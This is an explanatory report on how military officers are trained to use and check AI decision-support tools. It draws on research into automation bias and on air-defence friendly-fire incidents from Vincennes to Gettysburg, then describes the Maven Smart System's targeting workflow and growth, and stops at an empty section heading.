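# Training military officers to use and oversee AI decision-support systems

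## What officers are taught, and what checking a machine's advice demands

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends or ranks options, which a person can accept or reject. Armed forces use AI versions in headquarters, where staff officers collect information, work out plans and present options to a commander. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists uses that include telling friendly forces from hostile ones, spotting patterns in sensor data, routing units, allocating supplies, setting priorities for medical care and generating courses of action. A course of action is a candidate plan, and staff normally compare several before the commander chooses one. Most of these systems are still in development, but the United States, Israel and Ukraine have used some in war.

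Training officers to use AI decision-support software means teaching them to operate it and to notice when it is wrong. Research on the second skill predates current systems by decades, because pilots, plant operators and air-defence crews also struggled to notice when simpler machines were wrong.

### The layers of instruction

The broadest layer of training is general AI literacy, which covers how engineers build and train a model, what it does well, and how it fails. Both individual schools and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War) write these courses, so no single office is responsible for the subject. The Army's Command and General Staff College, which officers attend in mid-career, now offers an elective called AI Basics. The U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* reports that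 the course's first class began with a question about how many students knew how their rifle worked, and quotes the instructor, Lt. Col. Timothy Williams, calling AI "just another weapon system."

An operator course is narrower and shorter. It covers how to work one system, such as where to click, what the colours mean and how to read a confidence score. The Army sets out this training in a System Training Plan, its master plan for teaching a new or modified system in units, in schools and through self-study. Units still do much of the work during fielding, when operational troops receive the system. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Leader's Guide to Equipment Fielding*, leaders then have to receive the equipment, account for it and train on it in a limited time, often while reorganising the unit.

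Commanders are responsible for the next layer, collective training, which turns trained individuals into a team. The Heritage Foundation's *Training* describes events ranging from an hour-long class for four people to a joint exercise with tens of thousands that lasts several weeks. With AI software, collective training lets a staff find out whether an analyst who spots a bad recommendation can stop it before the commander acts on it, which an operator course cannot show because each student works alone at a screen.

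Professional military education (PME) is the system of schools that officers attend between postings, from academies to staff colleges and war colleges. It teaches judgement more than how to use particular equipment. An article from the National Defense University describes PME's central problem as how to study war in width, depth and context, and AI chatbots as one of the new topics competing for room in the curriculum. The Army's staff college is under the Transformation and Training Command, which replaced the Training and Doctrine Command, as a February 2026 article in Small Wars Journal explains.

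Specialist careers have their own schools. In 2022, the Army's Cyber Center of Excellence was already struggling with tools that changed faster than its lessons. Its commander told Defense One (2022) that the center responded by teaching principles that stay the same as tools and methods change.

These layers depend on one another, which matters for new software. An April 2026 article in Small Wars Journal reports that when the Army redesigned its Master Leader Course, for senior sergeants, it stopped re-teaching tasks that units are supposed to teach. This saves classroom hours, but if a unit never teaches one of those tasks, the school won't either.

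### How long a course takes

Staff college courses go through five phases, according to 2019 slides from the Africa Center for Strategic Studies: analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation. Planners redesigning the existing Master Leader Course worked on the concept in fiscal 2025, scheduled trial groups for spring 2026 and set 14 July 2026 for the first classes at active-duty locations, between ten and twenty-one months after the concept work. In the Air Force, the analysis stage of a career course alone could once take two to three years, according to an article on MilitarySpot, though a newer method can update a whole course in a month or two.

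Under the Department of the Army's *Management of Army Individual Training Requirements and Resources* (2023), officials approve course seats and instructors once a year. A survey of who needs which course goes online by March, and course managers add new courses to the master list by 1 June. A review in September and October matches requests to resources, but does not consider new courses that missed the survey. A council of colonels then has 45 days to examine the result, and a committee of generals has 90 days to recommend approval. Planners first enter seat requirements for the third year of the forward budget programme, roughly three to four years ahead, and refine them as the year approaches. Urgent requests can go to a separate panel, which can change the programme for the current and coming year.

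The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 directs officials to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). This is a purchasing criterion, and vendors may not meet it. By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). A school could have written a course during that wait, but if new models arrive within 30 days, the model an officer uses may change several times between a course's first outline and its first class.

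The comparison is a little unfair to the schools, because the slow calendar governs seats and money, and a teacher can change the lessons in an existing course far sooner. The staff college's new distance course lets its writers add doctrine changes immediately, according to the U.S. Army's *Driving PME Transformation for the Total Force*. Drafting is also getting faster. According to Joint Knowledge Online's *Building Better, Faster* (2026), the Pentagon's joint online school once needed weeks to produce an outline and first content, and now gets a complete first draft from AI tools in hours, which experts then correct. But nobody can similarly shorten the time an officer needs with a system to learn where it goes wrong, and a new model may go wrong in new places.

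### Approving and verifying

A system might recommend a building as a target and attach a category, a location and a confidence score. The recommendation then enters the targeting process, which runs from identifying a possible target through checks and approval to the strike and its assessment. An officer can approve the recommendation with a click after confirming that it looks reasonable, that the paperwork is complete and that the commander has the authority to strike. To verify it before making the same click, the officer has to open the imagery, check when it was taken, look for a second source that does not depend on the first, and be prepared to reject the recommendation if the evidence does not support it.

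In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers install a machine because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so a person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions are "acceptable". But if human judgement was too weak for the task to begin with, it is unclear which decisions the person should accept. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She proposed that if people must check a machine's decisions in detail, it has to use methods and work at a rate they can follow, even where that is less efficient. She also cited an experiment in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

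Her argument is strongest when the officer has only the machine's output. But a headquarters often has other information, such as a patrol's report, a local liaison officer or a map of hospitals, and someone with less information than the machine on most things may still know a relevant fact that it lacks. Verification is therefore possible in principle, but it takes up time that commanders buy these systems to save.

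### Over-reliance, aversion and calibrated trust

Automation bias, or over-reliance, means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the US Army's Patriot missile system as an example. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews fired on allied aircraft that the system had classed as enemy missiles. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alert. In a hypothetical case, a watch officer sends a convoy down a road because the route-planning software shows no threat there, while a patrol's report of mines sits unread in the message queue.

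Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing: rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than one's own judgement. The usual military example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues (2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

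Calibrated trust lies between these, and it rises and falls with a system's actual reliability in a given situation. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example from aircraft carriers. During a catapult launch, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than even elite pilots do and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Their nearly complete trust is specific to this manoeuvre, and the Navy's flight manual still requires them to "closely monitor the catapult sequence".

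Training can address only some of the causes of over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues (2024) divide these causes among the user, the design of the software and the organisation that sets rules for its use, and an operator course mainly affects the user. Even there, a little training carries a risk. They cite behavioural research in which people who knew nothing about a technology tended to fear and reject it, while people with a little familiarity could become overconfident in it.

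### The arithmetic of oversight

Over-reliance and aversion trade off against each other, and a simple formula shows how. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *b* the chance that the officer accepts its advice when the advice is wrong, and *r* the chance that the officer rejects right advice and so errs. The share of decisions that end in error is then

E = (1 − a)b + ar

The first term covers cases where the machine is wrong and the officer follows it, and the second covers cases where the machine is right and the officer overrides it with a wrong answer. The first term depends on an unstated assumption that an officer who rejects wrong advice then gets the answer right. This assumption suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is hostile, better than a choice among five plans, where an officer can reject one bad plan and pick another bad one.

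Acting alone, the machine would err in a share 1 − a of cases. The officer therefore improves on it only if

ar < (1 − a)(1 − b)

or in words, if the officer spoils fewer right answers than he or she catches wrong ones.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. The officer accepts 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones. That makes 85 errors, from 40 wrong recommendations accepted and 45 right ones rejected. The machine alone would have made 100 errors, and suppose the officer alone would have made 200. Oversight helps, but it removes only 15 of the machine's 100 errors on balance, because the officer catches 60 and adds 45. The table varies the case, and all its figures are invented or calculated from invented ones.

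| Machine's accuracy (a) | Accepts wrong advice (b) | Rejects right advice and errs (r) | Officer with machine (E) | Machine alone | Officer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 5% | 8.5% | 10% | 20% |
| 98% | 40% | 5% | 5.7% | 2% | 20% |
| 98% | 90% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2% | 20% |
| 70% | 90% | 0.5% | 27.4% | 30% | 20% |
| 70% | 40% | 5% | 15.5% | 30% | 20% |

In the second row, the machine has improved and the officer has not changed, yet oversight now nearly triples the errors. This is because the officer can catch only 20 machine mistakes but could wrongly reject any of 980 right answers. To avoid adding errors overall, this officer would have to wrongly reject no more than about 1.2% of right advice.

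The officer in the third row has learned to rely on the machine, and catches two mistakes in a thousand cases while causing about five. The result is close to what the machine would achieve alone, and usually this does little damage. In the fourth row, an officer with the same habits works in a setting that the machine handles badly, perhaps because the enemy has begun to use decoys. The officer and machine together do worse than the officer would have done alone. The sceptic in the last row, whose interference did harm when the machine was right 98% of the time, does better than both. In these terms, calibrated trust means that *b* and *r* change when *a* changes, which is difficult because no screen displays *a* for today's conditions.

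Drilling officers never to overrule the machine is therefore a poor way to reduce *r*, because it eliminates their correct overrides along with their mistaken ones. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, argues more generally that human variability, which designers tend to treat as a liability, is an asset that most of their own remedies depend on.

E also counts all errors equally, which a headquarters should not do. If approving a strike on the wrong building is ten times as bad as rejecting a valid target, the machine alone in the second row has a weighted error score of 20 × 10 = 200, while the officer with the machine has 8 × 10 + 49 = 129. The oversight that looked harmful is therefore worth having. Whether a human check helps depends on which mistakes a commander most wants to avoid and on two rates that commanders seldom know. Experimenters can measure these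 rates, and Kahn and colleagues measured the one for wrong advice with 236 West Point cadets.

### Why reliable machines are harder to watch

Engineers can raise *a*, but *b* tends to rise with it. Bainbridge gave several reasons, drawing on chemical plants and flight decks. One is that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, as experiments since the 1940s had shown. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

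Another reason is skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, including when a machine has taken over the task. People retrieve knowledge well when they use it often, and they build it up only by using it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained from manual work, which the next generation would not have. Similarly, a military staff officer who has never built a target file or a plan by hand has nothing to compare the machine's version with.

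Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the existing experiments and traced the problem to attention. Complacency, which they define as monitoring a machine too little, appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task, as it does for a staff officer on a busy night. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

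None of this is a reason to choose a less accurate machine. In the invented table, as accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, the share of wrong advice that gets through (*b*) rises from 40% to 90%, but the number of such cases still falls from 40 in a thousand to 18. However, the outcome is worse when the machine fails. A lecture hosted by NASA states the general rule that more automation brings greater benefits when it performs correctly and greater problems when it does not. It proposes showing people more of how the machine reaches its output as a partial remedy.

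Parts of Bainbridge's argument apply only loosely to a headquarters. Her operator waits for a rare alarm, whereas a targeting officer may have to answer a steady stream of recommendations, so the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display is less relevant. Feedback is probably worse in war. A plant operator who misjudges a valve soon sees the pressure change, but an officer who rejects a valid target may never find out, and one who wrongly approves a target may learn of the mistake weeks later or not at all.

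Bainbridge ruled out making the machine fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. She preferred regular hands-on work or, failing that, simulators. She warned that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so trainees need general strategies more than set responses. She thought they would forget most classroom theory without practical exercises. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

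## Air defence crews and automated systems, 1988 to 2024

Air defence crews have been doing the job Bainbridge described for about forty years. Their computers track aircraft and missiles, help to sort friends from enemies, and either recommend an engagement or start one. The crew may have a minute or less to object. These crews are specialists who drill on a single system. When they have shot down the wrong aircraft, investigators could usually establish what the screens had shown and what the crew had practised.

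### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with fighter jets. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony second by second with data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missile controls. The testimony and the tapes differed widely, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

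The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it, and never leaving its air corridor. Aegis also recorded the aircraft's replies to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that sends a coded signal to an aircraft's transponder and displays the reply. The Airbus replied throughout with code 6760 in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. The crew meanwhile believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them and gaining speed.

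The F-14 identification came from a separate device, a remote control indicator that shows IFF replies directly. One operator used it to question the contact and saw code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. The ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14s. But the operator had set the device to listen at the range of Bandar Abbas, and the setting did not follow the Airbus as it flew away. The reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, since atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far. The operator announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit, and a colleague typed "F-14" beside the track on the large shared screens, which showed the mistaken label from then on.

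The console showed the aircraft climbing, but a petty officer reported that it was descending. The petty officer repeated this in every gap in the talk on the circuit and by the end was reportedly shouting. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, concluded that the petty officer could not have been reading from the console. The senior air-warfare officer passed the reports to the captain without checking the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The captain, Will Rogers, was using his own display to follow the gunboats, and the large screens could not show altitude in real time. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recorded that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the plane was diving.

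The investigators brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who thought the crew had shown "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of a story discard the readings that contradict it. The crew had reasons to think the aircraft was hostile. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the Airbus had left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the ship's copy of the airline schedule. It also answered none of the ship's radio warnings. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 contacts, and only two were airliners.

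According to Crowe's review, Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, which was still a matter for human judgement. The usual account, in which the crew overruled a correct identification by Aegis, is therefore too simple. The crew disregarded a correct altitude and a correct transponder code, and the air-warfare officer seems not to have looked at the altitude at all. They made the opposite mistake with the F-14 label, trusting a machine's reading that they should have checked. Within a few minutes the same people relied too much on one display and ignored another, so telling them to trust machines more, or less, would have addressed only half of the problem.

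The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last mistaken report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft would still have been unidentified, silent and approaching, and could have attacked from its true altitude. However, Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles and chose to wait, which suggests that a correct report could have changed his decision.

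Vincennes had the Navy's top readiness ratings, but it had deployed at a few days' notice and missed two exercises meant for ships going to the Gulf. In May, off the Philippines, the crew practised picking out 17 attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic, mainly by using Mode IV, an encrypted reply that only friendly military aircraft can give. The exercise therefore taught them to separate friendly military aircraft from all others. In the Gulf they had to tell airliners from enemy fighters, and neither replies in Mode IV. Rogers had also moved a trusted air-warfare officer to a new position, and the replacement had not finished qualifying, which weakened a check on the reports.

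Most of the remedies concerned equipment. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and nobody was disciplined.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode's logic to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air where mistaken identity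 is much more likely, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to work through each step of an engagement, so they switched to automatic mode. The Army came out of the war very confident in automatic operation. Hawley described the risks in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect. In the following years, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

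On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* partly blamed the criteria in Patriot's computer. These criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending to land matched them. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had probably lost power, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery was following its self-defence rules when it fired.

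Commanders then wanted a second check before any further launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Later, electromagnetic interference produced a radar track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But in automatic mode, only the standby setting was preventing a launch, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached, found no missile, and hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

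Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The commanders had already accepted that Patriot could be wrong, so they had added a human check, but it depended on one person remembering what the software would do next. This failure was different from trusting a wrong classification. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

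The crews also had very little time. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the shootdowns, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A longer check was also impractical. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required crews to get its specific permission for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get that permission, Hawley says the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat.

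The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still rated Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The board criticised the system for being set up for a heavy missile attack, with largely automatic operation and operators "trained to trust the system's software". The war in Iraq instead involved nine missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights.

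Because of this ratio, a very accurate system can still produce untrustworthy alarms. Suppose the software wrongly marks one friendly flight in 20,000 as an enemy. Over 41,000 flights, it would produce about two false targets. With nine real missiles, two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, would be against the wrong target. Patriot's actual record was also two out of eleven. The calculation is rough, because one flight could pass several batteries and the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false track rather than a misclassified aircraft. But it shows that a crew could watch thousands of correct classifications, reasonably conclude that the system was nearly always right, and then face a launch decision with almost a one in five chance of being wrong. In the previous section's formula, the crew would have learned *a* for all traffic, but needed to know it for the rare contacts marked hostile.

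Training did not correct this impression. Hawley writes that the Army trained soldiers to certify them for the duty roster and measured success by whether they completed set procedures. The Army's own board criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. In Hawley's view, crews trained this way cope badly with anything unusual, as the software does. Hawley had predicted the accidents and so had a stake in this explanation, but British investigators and the Defense Science Board separately named training as a factor.

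The board called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to Mode IV, which had performed poorly in exercises before the war as well. The Army changed its teaching, and trainees now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn how to question a classification. But according to Hawley, by 2017 courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and crews in operational tests still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

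Hawley advises basing trust on experience of when the system is right and wrong, giving crews long hands-on practice with difficult cases, and testing software with users while designers can still change it. He would keep automatic mode, because a mass missile attack would overwhelm a crew approving every shot. But he doubts that training can fully solve the problem. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise such a system, and he considers it unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably.

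### USS Gettysburg

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed within about 100 feet of another jet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. The Navy published a 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many conclusions blacked out.

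Much of the trouble began before the night of the shootdown. Air Force Times, citing the investigation, reported that Gettysburg and Truman had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. Their joint training included a group exercise of only two days. One strike group official complained that when something failed, the group had no time to test a different approach and had to tick off the item and "move down the list." Gettysburg reached the area on 18 December, three days before the shootdown, and joined a campaign in which Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times.

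The equipment was failing too. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had outages for weeks beforehand and was down for about three hours that night. The strike group also left a series of IFF faults largely unaddressed. These included out-of-date IFF video and missing displays for Mode 5, an encrypted military mode, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

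The plan for the night added to the confusion. Not every unit received the air defence briefing. The Houthis responded to American strikes sooner than expected, so commanders diverted strike aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called superiors to object. Later, watchstanders on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They had the two jets marked as "unknown", and someone then mistook at least one for an anti-ship cruise missile. The investigators blamed distraction and an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

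A hypothetical example shows why this belief was dangerous. Suppose 200 friendly aircraft and two enemy missiles approach a ship. If one friendly transponder in 1,000 fails to answer, a silent contact is an enemy missile about 91% of the time. If one in 20 fails, about ten friendly aircraft are also silent, and a silent contact is an enemy missile only about 17% of the time. The crew sees the same lack of reply in both cases. To interpret it, they need to know how well IFF has been working that day, which is easier to learn from maintenance reports than from the tactical display.

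Other people might have stopped the mistake. The U.S. Navy listed three contributing causes in its summary: too little integrated training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning crew members firmly challenging a decision they think is wrong. A legal officer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the staff's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reported. The Navy removed Gettysburg's captain from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted blame for failing to assess the combined risk from the equipment and the group's lack of proficiency.

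### The Army's and the Navy's approaches

A month before the Gettysburg shootdown, Kahn and colleagues published a comparison of Patriot and Aegis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They attributed much of the difference in how crews used the two systems to Army and Navy policies, because the systems can do similar things.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
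|---|---|---|
| Identifying contacts | By hand or in an automatic mode | By hand or with three automatic functions, which crews can activate separately |
| Firing | An operator engages, or the system fires unless an operator stops it | The same two options |
| Doctrine | Automatic engagement as the default in 2002 | Preference for human decisions |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment can fail, and continual study |
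| Main accidents discussed | Friendly fire in 2003 | Iran Air 655 in 1988 |

They write that the Army relied more on automation, which its crews trusted too much, while the Navy relied more on people, and a Navy crew under stress failed to use correct information. They conclude that an organisation can influence automation bias, but that neither approach rules out an accident.

Gettysburg supports that conclusion but not the contrast between the services. If Navy culture makes crews sceptical of machines, its accidents should typically involve sailors disregarding a working system, but Gettysburg's crew believed that broken systems were working, which looks more like the Army's problem in 2003. Vincennes is not a clear example of scepticism either, given the misleading Mode II reply. The Navy preferred people to identify contacts and decide whether to fire, but they made those decisions with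 data from machines and could still trust it too much.

The Navy's written training did address the problem. A 1991 manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning, and tells crews who get no reply to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time is short, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." This rule is reasonable if friendly transponders rarely fail, but frequent failures make it dangerous. A written warning also has little effect on crews who have never practised with broken equipment.

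The comparison is also weak because it rests on so few cases. It sets one Navy accident against a few Army incidents in a single war, and nobody has published how often crews in either service correctly overruled their systems. Gettysburg adds only one case and cannot settle which approach is safer, but it does suggest that a unit's habits can matter more than the culture of its whole service. Hawley lists aircraft carrier decks and nuclear submarines among the organisations that stay reliable in dangerous conditions through constant wariness, and says Patriot units did not meet that standard. Gettysburg was escorting a carrier, and by the investigators' account its crew did not meet it either.

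### What applies to AI advisers

Patriot and Aegis mostly followed rules that people had written. After the Tornado was lost, British investigators could examine Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile and conclude that they were too broad. Patriot crews could, at least in principle, learn the rule behind such an error. An AI model that has learned from examples can also fail in unusual situations, but it usually has no list of rules to examine. Its instructors have to teach from records of its past failures, which go out of date when a new version arrives.

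The crews also differ from staff officers. Vincennes had top readiness ratings, and the Patriot soldiers worked on one weapon as their main job. A staff officer who has had a few hours of instruction on an AI tool knows far less about its faults. The officer will not necessarily do worse, because staff officers usually have more time. On Vincennes the check took only a glance at a console, but the crew had seconds to make it. A staff officer may need hours to find out whether a building is still a barracks, and may have many more buildings to check.

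The mistaken "F-14" label on the large screens is probably the closest parallel to problems with AI decision support. Once a sailor had typed it, others could not easily tell that it was a person's guess and not sensor data. AI software that combines patrol reports, old databases and imagery into one summary can hide the origin of a claim in the same way, and two sources that seem to agree may both come from the same mistake. Unlike a Patriot icon, a language model's answer can include reasons. These give an officer more to check, but fluent reasons may make a wrong answer more convincing.

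The F/A-18 case applies to any tool that passes its output to another system. An officer needs to know whether pressing "approve" saves a draft, sends a target to the next desk or starts an action, and whether someone has changed that setting since the last shift. An operator course can teach this in an hour, but the tactical director's mistake suggests that officers also need to practise it under pressure.

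Air defence incidents also left unusually good evidence. Aegis had recorded its data, so Fogarty's team could establish that the Airbus was climbing, but the tapes did not capture what the captain and senior air-warfare officer did at their consoles. To investigate bad advice from an AI system, a military would need to record the model version, the data it used, the exact question and answer, and what the officer opened before approving the advice. Without a record of what the officer opened, investigators cannot tell an officer who checked the evidence and misjudged it from one who never looked, and the two need different training.

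## The Maven Smart System and its operator courses

The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, is the US military's main AI decision-support platform. Many of its users are staff officers and sergeants who open it to look something up, file a report or move a task along. The US Army's basic course for them takes six hours.

### What Maven does for a user

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system publicly in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the demonstration, from raw data to a strike.

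Maven first puts data such as satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on a shared map. Stanley said decision-makers used to consult eight or nine separate systems every day. Users can switch each kind of data on or off, so two officers looking at the same area may see different data.

Recognition software marks objects that may be of interest. A user turns a mark into a "detection" with what Stanley called "left click, right click, left click", and the detection enters a workflow that leads towards a decision. Maven also contains a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Military Times reported in March 2026 that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Sources who spoke to CBS News (2026) in May described a more modest role, with Claude letting users ask questions about the data in plain English.

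The next step is pairing a target with a weapon. Maven proposes courses of action and helps the staff choose the best aircraft, battery or other asset for the attack. A user selects a course of action and passes it on to be carried out. In an exercise in Morocco that CBS News attended, a person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike.

Each step can go wrong. The image may be old, the software may mistake a bus for a launcher, or the proposed weapon may be too large for the street. But the officer who approves the strike sees a finished package, in which a detection somebody made with three clicks may already have a ranking, a legal text and a weapon attached. The detection can then look as certain as the "F-14" label did on the screens of the Vincennes.

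The effect of an operator's final click may also change. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026; CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network), a former senior defence official described two uses of Maven. Staff can use it to find targets for people to review, or they can run the targeting itself from Maven. The official called these "two fundamentally different things". An operator course written for the first use would leave out the most important lesson for the second.

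Since 7 July 2026, all Marine units have had to report their operations and activities through a Maven application called ODIN, according to Military Times' *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026). Marines now enter structured data instead of writing a narrative, and AI tools combine the entries into a dashboard for commanders. The number of Maven users is therefore much larger than the number who choose targets with it, and the Pentagon's published total does not separate the two groups.

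### From 2017 to 100,000 users

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to detect, label and follow objects in surveillance footage. Stanley, who later led the project, said people watching a screen for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things. The Pentagon thus built Maven partly because of the same weakness that Bainbridge described in plant operators.

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for up to $480 million, initially to serve five combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Stanley has since said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming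 the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. That status gives a system its own line in the defence budget. Feinberg wrote that the change would speed up adoption across the forces and secure long-term funding, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a Reuters story published by Free Malaysia Today.

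James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the growth to the war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps announced a licence that lets all its commands, including the reserves, use Maven on any network they can access. Personnel "at any echelon" can get an account (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

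Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at CSET, told DefenseScoop that formal training had not kept up because Maven was not a programme of record, the status that prompts the armed services to start organising training and maintenance for a system. She also thinks Maven grew so quickly because it had "very little structure". If she is right on both points, the Pentagon could not easily have had both fast growth and formal courses.

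### The Army's courses

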